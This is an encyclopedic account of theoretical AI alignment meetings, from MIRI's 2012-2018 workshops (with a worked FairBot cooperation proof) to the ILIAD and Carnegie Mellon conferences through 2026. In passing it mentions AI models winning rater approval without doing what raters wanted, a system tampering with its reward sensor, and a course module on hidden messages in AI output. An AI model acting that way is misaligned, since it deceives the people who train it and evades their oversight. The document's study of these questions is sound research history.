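# Conferences and workshops for mathematical and theoretical AI alignment since 2023

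## What theoretical alignment research is, and which meetings it has held since 2023

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing AI models. A smaller group works mainly with definitions, theorems and mathematical models, and since 2023 it has held its own conferences. Two in 2023 dealt with a single mathematical theory. Since then, the group has held a summer conference in Berkeley, ILIAD, and a smaller spring conference on the theory of agents at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. None of these conferences is large. Organisers planned for 150 to 200 people at the biggest, in August 2026.

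### The field and its questions

Companies commonly train AI models by rewarding answers that human raters approve of. A typical question in alignment is whether a model trained this way pursues what the raters wanted or only their approval. Alignment researchers take it for granted that a model can win approval without doing what the raters wanted. One participant in *What’s next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a written dialogue from November 2023, named this as a point that a busy scientist from another field could easily miss.

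Theoretical alignment research studies alignment through definitions, theorems and mathematical models, whereas an experimenter might test a particular model for flattery. For example, many different settings of a neural network's parameters fit the same training data, so a theorist asks which of them training will find, and what one can prove about how the resulting network behaves on inputs unlike any in the data. This approach is attractive because its results might apply to models that nobody has built yet, but there is a risk that they apply only to idealised models that nobody will ever build.

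Agent foundations uses tools such as logic, decision theory and probability to study what agents are and how they reason, decide and cooperate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, began this line of research. A reader who commented on the 2023 dialogue gave "how does having goals work?" and "How stable are goals?" as examples of its questions, and noted that neither is directly about human values. The reader thought this was appropriate, comparing the field to climate science, whose researchers mostly want to limit the harm from climate change but spend their time studying how the climate behaves.

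The participants in the dialogue were less relaxed. One had seen researchers get absorbed in puzzles about agency without connecting them to AI risk, and wanted the alignment problem to guide the choice of questions. Another commenter objected that nobody yet knows which concepts are right, so too much guidance now would push everyone towards the same ideas. Conference organizers have to take some position on this, if only when they decide whom to admit.

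Theorists want separate meetings partly because of how the field grew. According to Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, much of the early work on alignment took place at MIRI and on two internet forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Far more now takes place at machine learning conferences and inside AI companies, and it focuses heavily on near-term problems that can be studied by experiment. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel grant that there are good reasons for this focus, since capable models now exist and testing them is extremely useful, but they argue that there is still no good place in academic journals and conferences for abstract and long-term work.

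### The strands that recur in the programmes

Decision theory studies which action an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Theorists disagree most when another agent can predict the choice or runs the same program. Causal decision theorists count only what the act causes, evidential decision theorists also count what the act is evidence for, and logical decision theorists ask what would follow if the agent's program chose that act everywhere it runs.

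Logical uncertainty is a reasoner's uncertainty about what follows from what it already knows. For example, a program may have to put odds on the trillionth digit of pi being a 7 before it has time to compute the digit. Standard probability theory doesn't help, because it assumes the reasoner already knows every mathematical truth. Logical inductors, a topic at Carnegie Mellon, are algorithms that set such odds over time so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited money from them while risking a limited amount.

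A Bayesian learner has firm guarantees only if the true state of the world is among its hypotheses, but a computer is too small to fully represent the world that contains it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism as an attempt to avoid that assumption. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst-case expected result over the set.

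Researchers who study causal incentives draw an agent's situation as a diagram of causes and effects, and use it to work out which variables the agent would gain by influencing. For example, they might ask whether a system has a reason to tamper with the sensor that measures its reward.

The remaining strands are more about what a learning system comes to represent. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different learners, human and artificial, will settle on many of the same concepts, because only a small summary of any part of the world matters far away from it. For a gas, that summary includes properties such as temperature and pressure but not the position of each molecule. If the hypothesis holds, people have a better chance of finding their own concepts inside an AI model. Computational mechanics is James Crutchfield's framework for describing the information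 that a process stores and uses to produce its future. It groups together all histories that give the same odds for what comes next, so an ideal predictor needs to know only which group the process's history belongs to. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, of the research group Simplex, look for traces of such groups inside language models.

Singular learning theory is Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which measures how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the permitted error ε shrinks. For small ε, the volume scales as ε^λ, up to a logarithmic factor. In a model with one parameter w and error w², the settings with error below ε fill an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4),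 so λ is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide. When two solutions fit the data equally well, Bayesian learning favours the one with the larger volume of near-optimal parameters around it, so λ helps to predict which solution a learner will reach.

Watanabe had worked on singular learning theory for some 25 years before anyone applied it directly to deep learning, according to *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions*, an introduction for a workshop in Amsterdam in September 2023. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, the mathematician Shaowei Lin (2023) wrote that understanding the knowledge inside an AI system will not solve alignment on its own, but that a breakthrough there is probably part of any solution.

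The field is loosely defined. Iliad, the organisation that grew out of the ILIAD conference, also teaches a four-week course. *What is the Iliad Intensive?* (Iliad, 2026) lists twenty day-long modules for the April run. One module covered agent foundations and another covered singular learning theory. Others covered the mathematics of training, hidden messages in AI output, and debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having them argue against each other before a judge.

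### Kinds of meeting

The organisers of an invited workshop choose every guest and ask them to give a few problems their full attention for several days. MIRI's workshops of 2012 to 2018, where small groups tried to prove theorems together, were closer to this than to a conference. Invitations also reach people who would never apply. One participant in the 2023 dialogue thought that organisers need workshops, conferences and personal networks to find senior academics, and cannot rely on open applications. Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment, did something similar in Oxford when it followed a week-long conference with two days for senior researchers (*Timaeus's First Four Months*, 2024).

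Anyone can apply to an open-application conference, and the organisers either select among the applicants or stop admitting people when the places run out. For the Oxford conference, van Wingerden, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Apply for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference!*, recommended reading an introduction to singular learning theory first, but did not require applicants to have mastered the mathematics or to believe that AI threatens humanity. The Berkeley summit in June 2023 was even easier to join. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and Murfet (2023), in *Singularities against the Singularity*, aimed its first week at people with the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree and opened remote attendance to everyone.

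All seven conferences in the table below were free to attend. For the 2025 conference at Carnegie Mellon, the organisers offered meals but no help with travel or lodging, according to *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*. Those costs can keep students and independent researchers from attending.

Participants propose and lead most of the sessions at an unconference, so its quality depends on what they bring. In *Announcing ILIAD*, Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel (2024) admitted that this freedom "can be scary" and promised organised tracks as well.

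At an academic conference with reviewed papers, authors must finish a manuscript by a deadline and satisfy referees to get a talk. None of the meetings since 2023 has run purely on this model. The organisers of the second ILIAD added a version of it to an unconference. *Announcing ILIAD2* (2025) describes plans for peer review of submissions and featured talks for provisionally accepted papers. The organisers of the 2025 Carnegie Mellon meeting strongly welcomed papers but did not require them.

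### The meetings

Most of the recorded dates and sizes come from the organisers' announcements. For the 2026 meetings, these are *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) and *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* (2026). In the table, "planned" marks a figure from before the event, and "reported" marks one from after it.

| Meeting | Dates | Place | Organiser | Size | Way of entry | Source |
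|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit | 19 June to 1 or 2 July 2023 | Online, then Berkeley | Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet | Not stated | Free registration; limited accommodation in the second week | Lin; *Singularities against the Singularity* |
| Developmental Interpretability Conference | 5–12 November 2023 | Wytham Abbey, Oxford | Timaeus | Not stated | Application, until full | van Wingerden and colleagues |
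| ILIAD | 28 August – 3 September 2024 | Lighthaven, Berkeley | Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | Planned: 100+. Reported: about 120 | Application, selective | *Announcing ILIAD*; Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel |
| Agent Foundations 2025 | 3–7 March 2025 | Carnegie Mellon, Pittsburgh | Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and a co-organiser | Planned: 30–40 | Application; papers welcome | *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* |
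| ILIAD 2: ODYSSEY | 25–29 August 2025 | Lighthaven, Berkeley | Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and a co-organiser | Planned: 100+. Reported: 100+ | Application; separate review of papers | *Announcing ILIAD2* |
| Agent Foundations 2026 | 2–6 March 2026 | Carnegie Mellon, Pittsburgh | Iliad | Planned: about 35 | Application | Udell and colleagues |
| ILIAD III: AENEID | 3–7 August 2026 | Lighthaven, Berkeley | Iliad | Planned: 150–200 | Application | *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* |

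Only the figure of about 120 for the first ILIAD appears to be an attendance count. For ODYSSEY, the organisers' post-event page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*, gives the same "100+" as the advertisement, so it is little evidence of how many people came.

A meeting's length matters as much as its headcount, and both can be combined by counting person-days, where one person-day is one participant attending for one day. The estimate for the first ILIAD is between 600 and 840 person-days, because the organisers advertised five days but gave dates that span seven. Agent Foundations 2026 would come to about 175 person-days at its planned size.

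The table is incomplete. Iliad counted the 2026 conference at Carnegie Mellon as the third in its series, and a commenter on the 2025 announcement remembered one in 2023, which was probably the first. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) also lists a retreat in Amsterdam and a hackathon in Melbourne in autumn 2023. Singular learning theory now also has meetings with no stated connection to alignment. For example, MPI CBG in Dresden scheduled *Singular Learning Theory Days* for October 2026, aimed at researchers in singularity theory, statistics and machine learning.

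Gietelink Oldenziel put his name to at least six of the seven announcements, so the meetings' formats are less independent of one another than the variety of titles suggests.

### What the meetings are for, and what is in dispute

People have held three views of what a theoretical alignment meeting is for. MIRI's workshops were meant for proving theorems together, and the measure of success was whether participants left with new mathematics. The singular learning theorists of 2023 wanted to bring a branch of mathematics, and the people who know it, into alignment research. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, in AXRP's *38.2* (2024), an interview with host Daniel Filan, described running events as part of an outreach strategy. The organisers of ILIAD wanted to give several schools of theory a common forum. A participant in the 2023 dialogue had already argued that the field needs many approaches, because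 nobody knows in advance which details of agency a theory can safely ignore, and that their proponents can correct each other only where they meet.

People who share one of these views still disagree on other questions, such as whether theorists should meet separately from mainstream AI safety researchers. At a mainstream meeting, the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind discussed how theorists could make their work more useful to experimenters, a conversation that requires both groups to be present.

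Theorists also disagree about whether they need peer review. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel reported that some academics find alignment work sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, while some alignment researchers find academia slow and too attached to credentials. The two writers saw a good deal of truth in both complaints.

The hardest dispute to settle is whether the meetings produced anything that would not have happened without them. For example, it is unclear whether the Berkeley summit led to the founding of Timaeus. The four founders began planning Timaeus in June 2023, the month of the summit, but three of them were already working together in April, when they announced the summit.

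## MIRI's research workshops, 2012–2018: small groups proving theorems together

MIRI's first research workshop, held in Berkeley over eight days in November 2012, had four participants: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI; Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley; and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász from Google. They wanted a formal system that could reason about its own reasoning. This was difficult because Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that no consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. According to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a list of the meetings with their participants and results, the four got around this limit by letting the system assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. They proved that a suitable assignment exists, but the proof was non-constructive, so it gave no way of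 computing the assignment.

### The case for proving things together

A supporter of this kind of meeting would first point out how few people could do the work. Almost nobody studied these questions full time in 2012, and the mathematicians and programmers who might contribute were scattered across universities and companies. A workshop gave them several days free of other work, a short list of open problems and colleagues who already knew the background. The format also suits proving theorems, because a group at a whiteboard can sometimes find the hole in a proof within minutes.

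MIRI announced in March 2013 that at its April workshop the original four would work with eight more people for nine days, then continue alone for another thirteen. The guests included Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey from Oxford, Patrick LaVictoire from the University of Wisconsin, and Jacob Steinhardt from Stanford. MIRI credits the workshop with a better version of November's result, a paper on cooperation between programs, and an improvement to Benja Fallenstein's work on self-modifying systems.

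### Twenty-seven meetings

An older copy of MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 27 meetings from November 2012 to July 2018. A newer copy omits two of them and lists July's participants under April 2013, but it adds attendance figures for the 2016 colloquium series. The table combines the two copies.

| Series | Dates | Meetings | Length of each | People at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, probability and reflection | November 2012 – November 2016 | 9 | 7–22 days until May 2014, then 3 days | 4–13 |
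| Introductory workshops | May – August 2015 | 6 | 3 days | 9–11 |
| Self-reference, type theory and formal verification | April 2016 | 1 | 3 days | 8 |
| Colloquium series on robust and beneficial AI | May – June 2016 | 4 | 1–2 days | 14–20 |
| Machine learning and AI safety | August 2016 – April 2017 | 4 | 2–3 days | 8–17 |
| Agent foundations and AI safety | March 2017 | 1 | 2 days | 11 |
| Approaches in AI alignment | November 2017, July 2018 | 2 | 2–3 days | 10–13 |

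MIRI held long research workshops only until May 2014. The first seven workshops each lasted at least a week, and the other twenty lasted three days or less. If everyone stayed throughout and the April 2013 workshop went as planned, the first seven totaled about 570 person-days. That is nearly half the total for the whole series and slightly less than the low estimate for the first ILIAD.

The early meetings were all on logic, probability and reflection (a system's reasoning about itself). The September 2013 workshop was mostly about decision theory, and its guests included Wei Dai and Gary Drescher, who both worked independently. Everyone at the May 2014 workshop had been to an earlier one.

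In 2015 MIRI held six introductory workshops for people new to its problems. Three covered decision theory, two covered logical uncertainty, and one covered Vingean reflection, the problem of how an agent can trust a successor more capable than itself. Four MIRI researchers (Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Nate Soares) attended all six. The workshops had 40 guests in total, 35 of whom had not been to an earlier MIRI workshop. Participants heard about open problems in their workshop's topic and started projects on them, and some wrote up their projects on an online forum.

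The 2016 colloquium series had a broader purpose: MIRI wanted researchers with different approaches to talk to each other. Its four workshops covered transparency, robustness, specifying preferences, and dilemmas between several agents, and people came from Google Research, IBM Research, Oxford and many other institutions. The series was closer in purpose to ILIAD than to the November 2012 workshop.

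MIRI then held four workshops for people with a machine learning background, on long-term safety problems that they could model in existing systems. Topics included how to design a cost function that discourages side effects, and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once somebody optimises for it. The last listed meeting, in July 2018, was a weekend for research interns from MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley.

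### FairBot: a result worked through

The paper on cooperation between programs is a good test of the case for workshops, because its argument is short enough to follow in full. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player then gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

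Now suppose the players are computer programs that read each other's source code before choosing. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call a program CliqueBot if it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Nobody can exploit CliqueBot, but even a harmless comment added to one copy makes the two copies defect against each other. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

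FairBot looks for a proof instead. It uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, in which one can also state and prove facts about programs. Its rule is:

*Cooperate with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise defect.*

As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation.

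Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □P → P, where □P means "PA proves P", then PA proves P. So PA can prove □P → P only for statements P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising at first, because □P → P only means that PA can be trusted about P, and one might expect PA to prove that for every P.

The argument for two identical FairBots has four steps:

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
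2. If PA proves P, then FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes P true. PA can establish this from FairBot's code, so PA proves □P → P.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
4. The proof that each FairBot is looking for therefore exists. Both find it, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem is short, though the theorem can seem like a trick. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if PA proves L, then P". Suppose that PA proves L. Then PA also proves that it proves L, and from these it proves P. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P. If PA also proves □P → P, then it proves □L → P. This is equivalent to L, so PA proves L. PA therefore proves □L, and from □L and □L → P it proves P.

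Barasz and colleagues also give a version for two FairBots with different code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". By the two programs' definitions, □A → B and □B → A. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each separately, and then both programs cooperate. So □(A and B) → (A and B), and "A and B" follows by Löb's theorem. Because the proof doesn't involve comparing the programs' text, they can be written in different programming languages and can even search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems.

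FairBot cooperates with itself because its rule is to cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and to defect otherwise. A program with the opposite rule, which defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, would defect against itself by the same argument.

FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could defect and get 3 instead of 2. The paper therefore introduces PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. It has to search for the second proof in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that PA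 does not prove the false statement "DefectBot cooperates", and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

Barasz and colleagues use the common cold as an analogy for readers who feel sorry for CooperateBot. A cold virus could in principle mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost never does, so it is in effect cooperating. Yet nobody thinks they should cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

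### What the theorem establishes, and what the workshop added

The result shows that programs can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma without being copies of each other or open to exploitation. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether this means intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. Their programs exchange source code perfectly, and even versions with a limit on the length of proofs might need impossibly long computations. People can't read one another's minds nearly this well, and Barasz and colleagues are wary of applying the result to governments or companies.

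The theorem is also of little help in games with more than one good outcome. If two agents can divide a prize in several ways, each may hold out for the division it prefers, and FairBot's method does not settle which they should choose. The paper also did not find a satisfying sense in which PrudentBot is the best program to submit. For any program, someone can write an opponent that punishes it for being that program. The theorem covers only what the programs do to each other, so it leaves open whether AI systems that cooperate this way would do anything people want.

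Before the workshop, Vladimir Slepnev had proved the central fact, that FairBot cooperates with itself, in an unpublished draft. MIRI describes the April 2013 work as an improvement on earlier work by LaVictoire. The finished paper goes well beyond this result, defining a class of "modal agents", programs whose choices depend only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour, and showing how to calculate what any two of them will do. It also proves that a modal agent can cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot only if it considers how its opponent treats some third program. Two of the paper's six authors wrote a computer program to check the results. This is decent evidence that people can turn one person's proof into a theory at a workshop, and weaker evidence that new ideas begin there.

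Other researchers have kept using the result. A version of the paper appeared at a workshop of the AAAI-14 conference on artificial intelligence, according to the references in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Andrew Critch, who had been at the April 2013 workshop, addressed one of the result's limits in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) by proving a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners that can search only through proofs of limited length. He published a paper on the subject in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the FairBot derivation. Because later researchers still derive the result, it was probably worth the three weeks a few people spent on it, though none of this shows that the theorem has made any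 AI system safer.

### The results of July and December 2013

Löb's theorem helps two FairBots, but it hinders an agent that wants to build a successor. The agent wants to conclude that any action its successor proves safe is safe. If both use the same formal system, this is the principle □P → P again, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it only where it can already prove P. So the agent can't approve its successor's proofs before seeing them. It can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation is weaker than the last. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle and listed it as a topic of four of the first six workshops.

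The eight participants in July 2013 worked on this and on a question about probability, which was how a reasoner should learn which mathematical statements are true when it cannot prove them. A Π1 statement says that every number passes some test that a computer can carry out. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A single counterexample would refute it, so it seems reasonable to grow more confident as more numbers pass. A Π2 statement says that for every number there is another that stands in some checkable relation to it. One example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. No finite search can refute it, because the next pair might always lie further on.

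According to MIRI, the workshop's main result was a proof that these two kinds of learning can conflict. A reasoner whose confidence in every true Π1 statement rises to 1 may end up giving some true Π2 statements probability zero. This negative result was useful because it gave researchers reason to avoid a rule that looks obviously sensible. A participant in a later discussion called it "Will Sawin's Pi1-Pi2 Theorem", after a mathematician then at Princeton who had attended the workshop.

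MIRI's entry for July 2013 still described the proof as being written up when the list reached 2018. Such delays were common, so in December 2013 the organisers set aside time during and just after the workshop to write short, rough reports, as Fallenstein (2013) explained in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*. The thirteen participants produced seven reports, which MIRI released with their authors' names. Fallenstein wrote three, one of which constructed an endless sequence of sound theories, each proving that the next is consistent. An agent could use such a sequence to build successors forever without running out of theories, although each successor would still be weaker than the one before.

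Jeremy Hahn, a mathematician from Harvard, wrote up a problem that Christiano had raised. Suppose a reasoner learns that exactly 90% of the numbers up to some huge limit have a certain property. It should presumably assign a 90% probability to any one of those numbers having the property. The best existing proposal, by Abram Demski, gave about 50% for a number with a short description. Demski's method builds a complete set of beliefs by picking sentences at random, simple ones first, and accepting each one that does not contradict the earlier choices. It settles the numbers with short descriptions roughly by coin toss, long before the 90% figure constrains it, and the numbers with long descriptions bring the overall share to 90%.

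Hahn's report, *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, drew criticism straight away. One reader argued in the comments that the fault lay in the report's method of updating. If a reasoner learns that exactly one of three statements a, b and c is true, each should have probability 1/3. But if the method first tosses a coin for a, then a gets 1/2, and b and c get 1/4 each. Hahn apologised for how rushed the report was, but gave a case where the problem survives correct updating. If the method tosses for a first, and then for the statement "exactly one of the three is true", a is still true in half the cases where that statement holds. Demski's method did have a problem, though the report had not explained it well.

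Another reader thought Fallenstein's sequence of theories was useless because a single stronger theory could always replace it. Fallenstein answered that by this argument nobody should use any theory, because a stronger one always exists. These exchanges were a kind of review, and they happened within days because the reports were public. For July's theorem, readers had only a brief discussion in a blog post by Demski.

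Outside mathematicians also took part in the December workshop. John Baez, a mathematical physicist at UC Riverside with no position at MIRI, attended and wrote two blog posts about it. In a post published the week after the workshop, Fallenstein referred readers to Baez for an introduction to its two main themes, the Löbian obstacle and probabilities for mathematical statements. Nik Weaver, who had written a paper in response to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work on the Löbian obstacle, came for the first day and gave a tutorial on it. It's harder to say how open the workshops were in general. MIRI invited anyone with a strong mathematics background to apply for the December meeting, but it had already confirmed the thirteen people it later listed as participants.

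### Recruitment as a second purpose

MIRI also used workshops to find staff. Through a programme called MIRIx, it paid the expenses of people who organised their own local workshops. MIRI said it funded the programme to get more people thinking about AI safety, and to find researchers to invite to its main workshops or to hire. A MIRIx workshop could be as modest as a few friends reading papers together and going out for dinner.

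Sam Eisenstat followed this path. In February 2015, his *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) described a day when four people read and discussed papers on logical uncertainty. That May he attended MIRI's first introductory workshop, and by November 2017 MIRI listed him as staff.

Scott Garrabrant, the better-known case, attended the same workshop in May 2015 as a researcher from UCLA and was working at MIRI by August 2016. That year he was the lead author of "Logical Induction", which introduced the logical inductors that theorists still discuss at Carnegie Mellon. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* calls the paper a major breakthrough. If the three-day workshop brought Garrabrant to MIRI, it mattered more than most of the theorems that came out of the other workshops. The dates are consistent with that, but they don't show that he joined because of the workshop.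 He may already have been interested in MIRI's problems, since people who accept an invitation to a three-day workshop on decision theory usually are.

Of the eleven people from outside MIRI at the April 2013 workshop, four later appear on the list as MIRI researchers: Critch, Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor. Soares came to the December 2013 workshop while working at Google, and became MIRI's executive director in 2015. Among the other participants, Jan Leike, who attended in 2013 and 2015, later co-led an alignment team at OpenAI, and Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. MIRI invited people who were already promising, so their later careers reflect its choice of participants as much as the effect of the workshops.

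### Open Philanthropy's assessment

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker considering a large donation to MIRI, carried out an unusually thorough review of the quality of MIRI's research. MIRI chose five of its best recent results, four about logical uncertainty and one about systems that reason about themselves. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, all anonymous, reviewed the papers. Dewey, by then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare their impressions.

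Reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared all of the reviewed output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years but still gave $500,000, because it thought its own judgement might be wrong, valued MIRI's unusual perspective, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem.

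In its reply, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable. It had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much longer to discuss the work. Its main objection was that two papers by Garrabrant and colleagues, which the reviewers had thought unimportant, had led directly to logical induction, a much stronger result that MIRI had not yet published. MIRI conceded that its explanations might have been poor, or that the papers' importance was hard to judge from the papers alone.

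In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, Open Philanthropy announced a further $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, explaining that an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. Its advisers were still sceptical about MIRI's research on balance, and Open Philanthropy claimed only that the work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

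This may be only partial evidence about the workshops, because the five results did not include the FairBot paper or the reports of December 2013. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly because Christiano, one of its advisers, might have collaborated on older papers. But the four written papers had seven authors, all of whom had been to at least one MIRI workshop. The paper that impressed its outside reviewer most was by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had both attended the Oxford workshop in November 2013. The assessors Dewey, Christiano and Steinhardt also knew the format, having attended the workshop of April 2013. Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about the subject for longest, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. That could mean that outsiders need a lot of background to see its value, or that people who have spent years on a subject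 tend to think well of it.

### How the series ended

MIRI does not seem to have announced or explained an end to the workshops. They most likely ended because its research and recruitment both changed direction. In 2017 it began a new research programme that relied on building software, and late that year MIRI (2017) reported the first hires for an engineering team. In its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI asked software engineers to join and explained its decision to share less research by default. Keeping most of its results secret would have given it less reason to invite a dozen outsiders to work on them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described the policy as the most extreme response it had yet seen to worries about publishing dangerous research.

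MIRI now had workshops designed for recruitment. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports eight workshops that year for computer scientists and programmers who wanted to start thinking about AI risk. One participant joined MIRI full time, four became interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. MIRI also helped run a two-and-a-half-week summer programme, which had more than 170 applicants for 30 places and ended with participants writing up new analyses. This programme was the closest successor to the long workshops of 2013, although it was meant for people entering the field.

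Agent foundations research continued at MIRI without the workshops. In 2018 Garrabrant and Demski published "Embedded Agency", which presents the field's problems as parts of the single difficulty of describing good reasoning in an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The largest public result in decision theory that year was a variant of FairBot's game in which programs lose utility for modeling each other. Garrabrant rated the year's published progress in five areas, none higher than "weak-to-modest", though MIRI cautioned that much of its work was not public.

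By December 2020 the software-based programme had "largely failed", as Soares put it in a statement quoted in MIRI's newsletter (MIRI 2020). MIRI (2024) says it began cutting its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards policy and public communication in 2023. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI argued that alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that its best hope was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

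The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of work to yield significant results in the time available. Open Philanthropy's advisers had raised a similar worry about timing eight years earlier. MIRI had considered keeping the team as an independent group under its legal and financial umbrella, but decided against it. A reader of the announcement found MIRI's position odd, because halting AI development is meant to gain time for research on problems like these. A MIRI employee replied that its leaders thought agent foundations did more good than harm, but did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it themselves.

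Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. MIRI also discontinued MIRIx that year. The first ILIAD opened in Berkeley on 28 August, two months after the team left MIRI.

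## The singular learning theory meetings of 2023: bringing one branch of mathematics to alignment

The organisers of the 2023 meetings on singular learning theory wanted to find out how existing mathematics, set out in two textbooks by Sumio Watanabe, could be used for alignment, whereas the guests at MIRI's workshops had open problems and needed mathematics to solve them.

### Why build a meeting around one theory

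Almost nobody knew both singular learning theory and AI alignment. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that when he took up the theory, only Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan, were working on it. Alignment researchers were unlikely to learn it by themselves, because it relies on algebraic geometry, which computer scientists rarely study, and an hour's talk at a general conference would not have been enough to teach them.

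A meeting about one theory can spend a week on the basics. Meanwhile, the theory's experts can learn about the alignment problem from people who work on it, and if both groups stay on, they can start choosing research questions together. But the organisers commit to a theory before anyone knows whether it applies.

The experts may also need persuading before they will come. Murfet missed the first email from Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wanted to know what singular learning theory could say about alignment. When Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet replied that he didn't think it was useful. He changed his mind after reading more about alignment and talking with many people, especially his former student Matthew Farrugia-Roberts. Progress in AI had also made him doubt the point of spending decades on pure mathematics that a machine might soon do for a few cents. The field's most important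 recruit from mathematics thus came to it through emails and conversations before there was a meeting to attend, and by April 2023 he was helping to organise the Berkeley summit.

### Berkeley and Oxford

The Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit opened on 19 June 2023 with a week of tutorials. The Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute in Berkeley, streamed them online. The planned lectures covered topics from thermodynamics and algebraic geometry to introductory alignment. In the second week, participants met in Berkeley for research talks and a closer look at "toy models of superposition", small networks that researchers use to study how a network can store more features than it has neurons. The announced speakers included Murfet, the statistician Susan Wei, Shaowei Lin, Gietelink Oldenziel and Jesse Hoogland.

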